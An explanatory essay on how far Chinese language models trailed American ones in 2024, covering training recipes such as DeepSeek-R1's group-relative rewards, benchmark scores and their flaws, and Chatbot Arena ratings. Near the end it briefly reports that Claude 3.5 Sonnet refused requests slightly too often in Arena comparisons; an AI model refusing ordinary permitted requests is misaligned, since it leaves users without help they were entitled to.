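# Chinese and Western language models in 2024: how far apart they were, and whether public benchmarks showed it

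## The laboratories, the models and what "behind" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. By 2024 nearly all the strongest ones came from companies in the United States and China, but observers disagreed about how far apart the two countries were. The leading Chinese models scored almost as well as the leading American ones on the best-known public tests, and some observers concluded that China had caught up. Others thought the scores understated the gap. They suggested that developers may have trained on the test questions, that American companies may have had stronger models they had not released, or that Chinese laboratories may have been mainly good at repeating what others had already shown to work. These claims are about different things, and part of the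 disagreement came from using the word "behind" for all of them.

### How a laboratory makes a model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) used 14.8 trillion tokens to set the 671 billion parameters of its V3 model.

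Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Post-training then makes it useful for tasks such as answering questions. Developers usually begin post-training with examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the high-reward kind more likely. In the classic version, the reward reflects human preferences. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) described GPT-4 as a product of this sequence and found that post-training hardly affected exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model did as well on average as the finished one. In 2023, post-training mostly made a model more usable, while its knowledge and skill came from pretraining.

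In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, but does not explain how the training was done. It reports that scores kept rising both with more of that training and with more computing time per question. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

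A detailed public account of one such recipe came from DeepSeek, whose researchers Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out their method step by step. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer a simple rule can check, such as a sum with a definite result or a program that must pass certain tests. Each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*, and the training procedure compares that reward with the rest of the group:

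$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model. Nobody shows the model how to reason. An experimental version called R1-Zero, which had no worked examples at this stage, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. Its answers also grew much longer during training. Compared with GPT-4's exam results, this is a large change in where a model's ability can come from, and it gave laboratories a second way to build a top model, one that did not depend on ever larger pretraining.

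Laboratories also differ in how much they release. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host. OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed and did not disclose its size, hardware, amount of computing, data or training method, so outsiders could test the model but had to guess how it was made. Developers of open-weight models can withhold information too. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described its method but did not release the training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

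### Who the developers were

"Western" in this comparison means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned, and Mistral, which is French. The label is slightly broad, because every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models and their test results. Frontier models are the most capable ones available from any developer at a given date.

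Four of the Chinese developers were big internet companies: Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI were younger firms built around AI. DeepSeek was unusual because its money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had run before. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with Liang, describes a company that had no plans to raise outside money and worked on basic technology rather than commercial products.

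The table gives the main text models from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1.

| Release | Model | Developer | Country | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | closed |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | US | closed |
| May 2024 | Yi-Large | 01.AI | China | closed |
| 7 June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | China | open-weight |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | US | closed |
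| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | US | open-weight |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | US | closed, reasoning |
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | China | open-weight |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | China | chat service only, reasoning |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | US | closed, reasoning |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | open-weight |
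| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | open-weight, reasoning |

A model can have more than one release date. OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December, but released the version that programmers could call from their own software on 17 December. DeepSeek put V3's parameters online before announcing the model, as the programmer Willison noted at the time in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. A few days hardly matter when the gaps between models run to months. But OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and opened it to programmers on 16 April 2025, so the choice of date moves any comparison with o3 by almost four months.

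By the end of 2024, the original GPT-4's level was no longer unusual. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted 18 organisations with models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Five of the 18 were Chinese: Alibaba, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Tencent. A year earlier, Willison had wondered why only OpenAI could build a model that good. The models of 2024 are now old technology. On its release, o1-preview ranked second of the 71 models that Epoch AI was then tracking, but Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page has since ranked it 151st of 247.

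### Three meanings of "behind"

The simplest meaning of "behind" is a lower score on the same test, but scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how its final answer is chosen. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a separate scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. A laboratory can therefore appear to lead an equally good rival by comparing its own best figure with the rival's single-attempt score.

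"Behind" can also mean late, with the lag measured as the number of months between one country's models reaching a level of capability and the other's reaching it. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. The lag depends on how fast scores are rising as well as on the gap in points. If scores are rising quickly, a large gap may represent only a few months, while on a test where progress has nearly stopped, two points may take a year to make up.

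The last meaning of "behind" concerns where the ideas come from. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years between China and the United States, but that "the real gap is the difference between imitation and originality" (translated in UTS, 2025). Unless that changed, Liang added, China would always be a follower (CGTN, 2025, in Chinese and English). Liang complained more about a lack of confidence than a lack of money. Chinese investors and big companies had thought the gap too wide to close and had advised sticking to applications.

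DeepSeek's own R1 shows how far apart these meanings can lie. DeepSeek (2025) announced the model as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues give the figures behind that, in per cent correct:

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
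| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, in English) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 58.7 | 68.0 | not given | 63.7 |

The o1 column comes from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The other numbers are DeepSeek's own. R1 and o1 are level in mathematics, but R1 is four points behind in science and 17 behind on obscure English facts, so "on par" was accurate for the kind of problem that reasoning training targets but not for general knowledge.

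The delay was short. R1 came out a little over six weeks after o1, and a little over four months after OpenAI first published o1's scores. On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek had already shown a preview, which it described as equal to o1-preview on two mathematics tests (DeepSeek, 2024).

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits OpenAI's o1 series as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match the best released American model in mathematics while using an idea that an American laboratory had introduced.

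The evidence is mixed on how much that should count against DeepSeek, but if I had to judge, I would say less than the word "imitation" suggests.

OpenAI had kept its recipe secret, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. DeepSeek invented the group comparison in the formula above, which removes the need for a second model to estimate rewards. The standard method requires that model, which is usually about as large as the first. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. But press reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

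The American lead in reasoning models was OpenAI's, and two Chinese companies followed with their own before Google did. Alibaba released QwQ on 28 November 2024, three weeks before Google released its first reasoning model on 19 December. At the end of the year, Willison could find none from Anthropic or Meta.

### Strength that outsiders cannot see

All three comparisons depend on outsiders being able to observe what each side can do, and sometimes they can't because a model hasn't been released. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI published an AIME score of 74.4% for o1 but released only o1-preview, which scored 44.6%. For the next twelve weeks, outsiders could test only the much weaker model. The same problem arose again in December. When DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December, its natural rival was o1, but OpenAI had shown results from the unreleased o3 six days earlier.

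In both cases OpenAI at least announced what it had. Progress is fully hidden when a laboratory says nothing, leaving outsiders no model to test and perhaps no document to read. Chinese laboratories could hide progress as easily as American ones. A comparison of released models shows which side had released the more capable models by a certain date. Concluding which side could do more requires a further argument about how long each holds its models back.

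The usual tests can also miss the strengths of a model that is fully available. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored higher than the stronger full o1 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, by 92.3% to 90.8%. On AIME, the full o1 was 30 points ahead. MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the maximum for a test to separate them. OpenAI had stopped relying on two well-known mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, for the same reason.

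Harder questions do not fix this if they are all of one type. Under the LessWrong post *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today. It's available via chatbot*, one commenter reported that the new model was exactly as good as o1-preview at competition mathematics but noticeably worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. This was one person's brief test, but it fits the pattern in DeepSeek's own table, where results for mathematics and factual knowledge diverge.

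The choice of test could favour either side. GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V3 by 13 points on obscure facts in English but lost to it by nine on obscure facts in Chinese. Testing only in English would have missed DeepSeek's advantage in Chinese.

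## Scores on fixed public tests

Much of the case that China had caught up rested on public benchmarks, tests whose questions anyone, including the people who build the models, can download. The most widely reported figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). It gives the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in percentage points, on each of four tests.

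| Test | Contents | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | about 11,500 college-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 12,500 competition mathematics problems | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 handwritten programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Scores on MMLU, MMMU, MATH and HumanEval are the percentage of questions a model gets right. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. MMMU questions include images, such as charts, maps or chemical structures. When researchers introduced MATH in 2021, models solved only 6.9% of its problems. For HumanEval, the model writes a short program and a computer checks whether it works. The usual measure, pass@1, counts only one attempt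 per problem.

In twelve months, a large American lead had almost disappeared on three tests and shrunk on the fourth. The news site Axios reported this under the headline *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). The headline was true of ordinary chat models but much less true of frontier models, because the comparison seems to have left out the strongest American models on at least one of the tests.

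### Who ran the tests

Stanford HAI collected the scores from leaderboards, company papers, blog posts and product announcements rather than running the tests itself, and it assumed that the companies' figures were accurate. It does not name the models behind the gaps in scores.

A lead of 0.3 points means little because the same model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on the prompt and who runs the test. Google reported an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra using a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, which other developers had not done. With a special prompting method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 100% on HumanEval. According to Stanford HAI, the MMLU scores that developers report sometimes differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers later measure.

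Chinese companies might also have exaggerated more than American ones, which would make the gap look too small. Epoch AI tested for exaggeration by running GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, on the best model it had evaluated from each of eight developers. Seven of the eight had published a score of their own:

| Model | Country | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
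| GPT-5 | US | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | US | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | US | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | China | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 71.5 | 71.7 |

Both Chinese figures were consistent with Epoch AI's. The difference for Qwen 3 was 0.4 points, about a seventh of the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.7 points in Epoch AI's measurement. The five American figures were all slightly higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.6 points on average, but chance could explain each difference on its own. The comparison would not have detected an exaggeration of less than about five points for any one model.

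It also came too late to settle the matter for 2024. Its table includes R1, from January 2025, and Qwen 3, from later that year, but not Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The R1 paper provides a little indirect evidence about V3's generation. It compares DeepSeek's models with GPT-4o, which DeepSeek tested itself. DeepSeek's figures for GPT-4o on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics exam are all within a point of OpenAI's own (88.0%, 50.6% and 9.3%), which suggests that DeepSeek didn't make its rival look worse through careless testing.

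Rerunning a test can reveal a falsely reported score or a prompt chosen to raise the score, but it can't reveal contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A model that has memorised the answers will do equally well whoever runs the test.

### The missing reasoning models

Stanford HAI does not name the models it compared, but the American model in its MMLU comparison was almost certainly not OpenAI's o1-preview. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 92.3%, the highest MMLU score Stanford HAI records, so a Chinese model 0.3 points behind it would have scored 92.0%. DeepSeek-V3, which came out in the last week of the year, scored 88.5%, and even R1 reached only 90.8% the following January. The American model was probably an ordinary chat model with a score just under 89%.

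Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by only 0.1 points on MMLU at the end of 2024. The closed models in that comparison could include o1-preview only if an open-weight model had scored 92.2%.

If o1-preview is included, V3's deficit on MMLU is 3.8 points.

The MMMU gap may well be measured from a reasoning model, o1, which had the best score on that test at 78.2%. A gap of 8.1 points would then put the best Chinese model at 70.1%, which is plausible. If so, the four gaps do not all compare the same kinds of model, and the large gap on MMMU may be due as much to o1 as to the test's use of images.

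Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with trivial and faulty questions removed and more answer options added, support the idea that the gap depended on which American models were compared. In Stanford HAI's chart of the results, the best Chinese model from 2024 is V3, with 75.9%, about two points behind the best ordinary American chat models and 4.4 points behind o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. R1 then took first place with 84.0%, although the chart does not include the full o1.

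### Why a shrinking gap need not mean catching up

Even when the right models are compared, percentage points are a poor measure of the distance between them if scores are high. Suppose one model gets 50% on a test and another gets 60%. Their odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are 1 and 1.5, so the stronger model's odds are 1.5 times as good. If the weaker model gets 96% on an easier test, its odds are 96/4, or 24. If the stronger model's odds are still 1.5 times as good, they are 36, which corresponds to a score of 97.3%. The gap between the same two models is then 1.3 points instead of 10.

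There is a theoretical reason for comparing odds. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the usual practice of summing up a model by its total score. They show that if the total really captures everything a test reveals about a model's ability, and if the answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

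$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

Here *θ* is the ability of the model and *z* is the difficulty of the question. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \theta - z$$

When two models answer the same question, the difficulty *z* cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on their abilities. The gap in percentage points still depends on the difficulty, and is widest when the models get about half the questions right and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. If the weaker model gets only 4% on a very hard test, the stronger one in the example gets 5.9%.

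Real tests follow this formula only roughly, since models have more than one kind of ability, but it allows a rough check on how much of the narrowing on MMLU came only from scores approaching 100%. If the best American model at the end of 2023 was GPT-4, with 86.4%, a lead of 17.5 points puts the best Chinese model at 68.9%, and GPT-4's odds of answering a question correctly were 2.9 times as high. If that ratio had stayed the same while the best Chinese score rose to V3's 88.5%, the best American score would have been 95.7% and the lead 7.2 points. High scores alone could therefore have cut the lead to about 7 points, but not to the actual 0.3. Chinese developers had caught up with the ordinary American chat models on this test.

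The Chinese models had not caught up with o1-preview. Its odds of answering an MMLU question correctly were 1.56 times DeepSeek-V3's, slightly more than the ratio of 1.5 between scores of 60% and 50%. On MMMU, the ratio was 1.53 if the American score was o1's. The two leads were almost the same in odds, although the MMLU lead was 3.8 points and the MMMU lead was 8.1.

MMLU also has a weakness that odds do not correct. OpenAI's own results show what happened when it moved from GPT-4o to o1:

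| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 12 |

The ratio of odds was nine times as large on MATH as on MMLU. It should have been similar on all three tests if MMLU's only problem was that it was too easy. Many MMLU questions depend on whether a model knows a fact, and longer reasoning does not help much with that. MMLU, the most famous test, was therefore a poor measure in late 2024 of longer reasoning, the most important American advance of the year.

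HumanEval had a simpler weakness. It has only 164 problems, so a lead of 3.7 points is a difference of six problems. For a model that solves 90% of problems like these, chance in which 164 are on the test typically moves the score by more than two points.

### Faulty questions

Small gaps are even harder to interpret because some of the official answers are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. The experts looked for unclear questions, questions with no correct option or more than one, and wrong answer keys. After weighting by subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. In virology, the figure was 57%.

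That makes about 900 faulty questions in MMLU, while a lead of 0.3 points amounts to about 42 questions. The faults also lower the highest score a model can expect, because a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. If that maximum were 95%, o1-preview would have fallen 2.7 points short of it and V3 6.5 points, more than twice as far.

Removing the faulty questions changed the rankings but did not consistently favour Chinese or Western models. Gema and colleagues re-ranked ten leading models on the subjects with the most errors. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B fell from first to eighth in college chemistry but rose from tenth to second in professional law. Each subject had at most 100 questions, so a few answers could move a model several places. In law and formal logic, models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The researchers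 suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty questions.

Some published error rates are much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of invalid questions at between 2% on a mathematics part of MMLU and 42% on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school word problems. These figures come from Truong and colleagues, who used a statistical method to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each test, such as those that models tended to get wrong despite doing well elsewhere. Experts then examined only those 50, so the figures do not describe whole tests. The highest share they confirmed as faulty was 84%, or 42 out of 50, so Stanford HAI seems to have mistaken a count for a percentage. For GSM8K as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5%.

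Automatic marking can distort scores more than bad questions do. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K and judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of marking faults. In one case the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults penalise a model for how it writes its answers, and they can seriously distort a comparison between countries. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared on the original GSM8K, but rose to second from the top after other researchers had cleaned up the questions.

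The share of faulty problems in MATH is known only roughly. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) flags between 4.25% and 8.18% of its problems for review, depending on which models supply the answers. Some of the flagged problems may be sound, but even if only half were faulty, the faulty ones would outnumber the problems that made up the American lead of 1.6 points.

### What a Chinese test found

SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that describes itself as independent, tests language models in Chinese. *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises SuperCLUE's October 2024 report. The best international model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 30.12% in May 2023 to 1.29% in August 2024, then rose to about 8% after OpenAI released o1-preview.

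A Chinese tester using Chinese questions found the same narrowing as Stanford HAI, and also found the reversal that seems to be absent from Stanford HAI's MMLU figure.

The overall figure averages very different results. In the humanities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, a version of GPT-4o and the best Chinese models nearly tied, at 77.10 and 76.96. On SuperCLUE's hard questions, which test advanced reasoning and the ability to follow precise instructions, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09.

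One of them concerns a company that wants as many people as possible at a conference. Food costs *c* per person. The hall has an area of *A* square metres, and the rent per square metre is *k* times the number of people, *p*. The total must not exceed 1,000,000 yuan, and the hall holds at most *P* people. The cost is therefore

$$p(kA + c) \le 1{,}000{,}000$$

and the answer is either 1,000,000/(*kA* + *c*) or *P*, whichever is smaller. None of this is advanced, but a model has to turn the story into a formula and remember the limit on the size of the hall. The question also demands a particular technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, although simple division would do. On another question of this type, about choosing courses within a budget, the Jamestown Foundation notes that Chinese models often left out crucial steps while o1-preview solved the problem.

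Small differences in reliability compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Reasoning training targets such long solutions, so o1's advantage grew with the length of the problem. The same training made little difference on questions that need only one or two steps, such as many in the humanities.

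Chinese developers had taken more than a year to nearly catch up with models like GPT-4o when OpenAI reopened the gap in September with a new kind of model. The jump was more sudden because the measure compares only the best model on each side, so one company's release could move it even though other American developers had not suddenly become stronger.

The 8% lead also dates from a short period when none of the main Chinese developers had yet released a reasoning model to compete with o1. SuperCLUE's report came out after o1-preview was released on 12 September and before DeepSeek released its first reasoning model on 20 November.

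Among open-weight models, however, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5, the predecessor of V3, both beat the best of Meta's Llama models on SuperCLUE's questions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.90, only 2.34 points below the average of the world's five best closed models. The lead over Llama depended partly on the language. On MMLU-Pro, which is in English, Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3%, slightly above Qwen2.5-72B's 71.6%. But Llama had more than five times as many parameters, and by the end of December V3 had overtaken it in English too.

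The Chinese advantage was largest among small models, the kind that can run on a phone or a laptop. In SuperCLUE's tests, Chinese models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored on average 7.14 points higher than foreign models of that size. The best of these small models was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which scored 60.61. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 55.48.

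## Blind votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena avoids two weaknesses of fixed tests. Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't simply train their models on a published list, and there is no answer key that could contain mistakes. The research organisation LMSYS opened the site in 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

A visitor types a question, and two models picked by the site answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a draw or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

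### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, therefore adopted the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe its replacement, the Bradley–Terry model, which looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. On the Arena's scale, and leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

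$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's rating. This is the Rasch formula again, with the strength of the opponent in place of the difficulty of the question. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, A's rating should be about 100 points higher. Two models need not meet at all, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

### The American lead from 2024 to 2026

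Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on Stanford HAI's data, shows the best American model 103 points ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 23 points ahead in February 2025. Under the formula, the American model's expected win rate fell from 64% to 53%, just over half.

| Date | American lead, in points | Expected American win rate | Style control |
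|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 103 | 64% | no |
| February 2025 | 23 | 53% | no |
| February 2025 | 5 | 51% | yes |
| March 2026 | 39 | 56% | yes |

Style control corrects for the length and formatting of answers. It explains at least part of the difference between the two figures for February 2025, and figures with style control are not comparable to figures without it.

The Chinese model in both of those figures was DeepSeek-R1, which came out on 20 January 2025, so neither figure describes 2024. Chinese models' positions rose and fell during 2024. On 20 May, 01.AI's Yi-Large ranked seventh in a field of 44, according to the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2024). The field also included Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. At the end of August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) listed 20 leading models, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was 16th on a separate list for hard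 prompts.

The highest-placed Chinese model was 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, which entered the leaderboard in October in sixth place, tied with xAI's Grok-2. It ranked between second and fourth in Chinese, mathematics, coding and hard prompts, according to *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). Kai-Fu Lee, the company's founder, stressed that it had passed the May version of GPT-4o, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024).

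No Chinese model led the overall leaderboard in 2024. A version of GPT-4o was first in August. Google took first place on 14 November, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it a day later.

R1 brought DeepSeek close to the top of the ratings within weeks. Without style control, Stanford HAI gives DeepSeek 1,362 points in February 2025, behind only Google (1,385) and OpenAI (1,366). xAI had 1,288 and Anthropic 1,284. With style control, R1 was five points behind o1. In one passage of its 2026 survey, Stanford HAI says DeepSeek had surpassed the top American systems, but in the figures it prints, DeepSeek was only nearly equal to them.

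The American lead has since grown, from 5 points to 39 in about a year on the same style-controlled scale. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the best Chinese model, had 1,464. xAI, Google and OpenAI were also ahead of ByteDance, with OpenAI the closest at 17 points. Stanford HAI nevertheless called the gap "effectively closed", which is fair if the comparison is with May 2023, when GPT-4 led by more than 300 points.

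By July 2026 Anthropic held the top five places, with Claude Fable 5 first, according to Elmarhar's *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (2026). That meant the best Chinese model could have ranked no higher than sixth, the place Yi-Lightning had held in October 2024.

### Why "2.7%" means little

Most readers saw the March 2026 gap expressed as a percentage. Fortune (2026) reported that the American model led "by just 2.7%", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the number in October. That percentage is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's 1,464 points.

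The percentage lead depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues note that adding the same number to every rating leaves the statistical model unchanged, because the formula uses only differences. The American lead would become 1.6% if the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, and 8.4% if it subtracted 1,000. In both cases, voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

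Percentages also distort the trend, because the top ratings have risen. Stanford HAI reports the January 2024 gap of 103 points as 9.26%. The same gap above a Chinese model with 1,464 points would be only 7.0%, even though the win rate would be the same.

China Daily reports the 2.7% figure alongside a gap of about 3% from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure had been 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May, so it evidently measures something else and does not confirm the 2.7%.

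### What the votes reward

A vote records which answer a person liked, and people like long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this from content, LMSYS added style to the formula. For length, it used

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where *L* is the number of tokens in an answer. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The calculation then estimates how much length, headings, bold type and lists each sway voters, and rates the models with that influence removed. Length had about eight times the effect of lists, the next most important feature.

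LMSYS found that the correction moved GPT-4o mini from sixth to 11th, Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. The one Chinese model on its lists, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rose two places on hard prompts. These shifts, together with the fall in the American lead from 23 points to 5 in February 2025, suggest that style had been helping the top American models more than the Chinese ones. The evidence is thin, however, because the two February figures come from different editions of Stanford HAI's survey, and other changes to the ratings may account for part of the difference.

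Style control can also remove too much. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, which is a real advantage, and LMSYS acknowledged that its method can't tell the two apart. LMArena later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Models also lose votes when they refuse requests. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, examined votes between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too often. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, thought Claude 3.5 was better in daily use than a Gemini model that ranked far above it. The comparison between countries uses each side's top model, so a low rating for Claude makes the American side look weaker only if Claude would otherwise have been first.

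Voters also miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck 160 comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But the voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the weaker Llama 2 13B in only 81% of cases, while the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89%. On the Arena's scale, the voters' preference amounts to a gap of about 250 points, and the experts' to about 330 and 370. This error makes weaker models look closer to stronger ones, so it would have understated the American lead.

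Easy questions have the same effect. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 questions from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. The 23-point American lead of February 2025 also implies a 53% win rate, so a small overall gap can coexist with a very large one on difficult work.

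Whether it did so in 2024 is less clear. Yi-Lightning ranked higher on hard prompts, mathematics and coding than it did overall, while a model that owed its high rank to easy questions should have ranked lower in those categories. But its developer, 01.AI, reported a "notable disparity" between the model's Arena results and its scores on academic tests. The company attributed this to its focus on practical use instead of benchmarks.

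The mix of languages puts Chinese models at a disadvantage. In the votes up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Yi-Lightning ranked higher in Chinese than overall, which suggests that the American lead would have been smaller with more Chinese-speaking voters. Chiang and colleagues say most voters were probably hobbyists and researchers, but it is unclear which country's models this favours.

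### Private tests and the Arena's reply

The most serious criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed two million votes on 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately before release and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google 10. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer with models on the board.

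Picking the best score from several versions of a model exaggerates its strength even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average.

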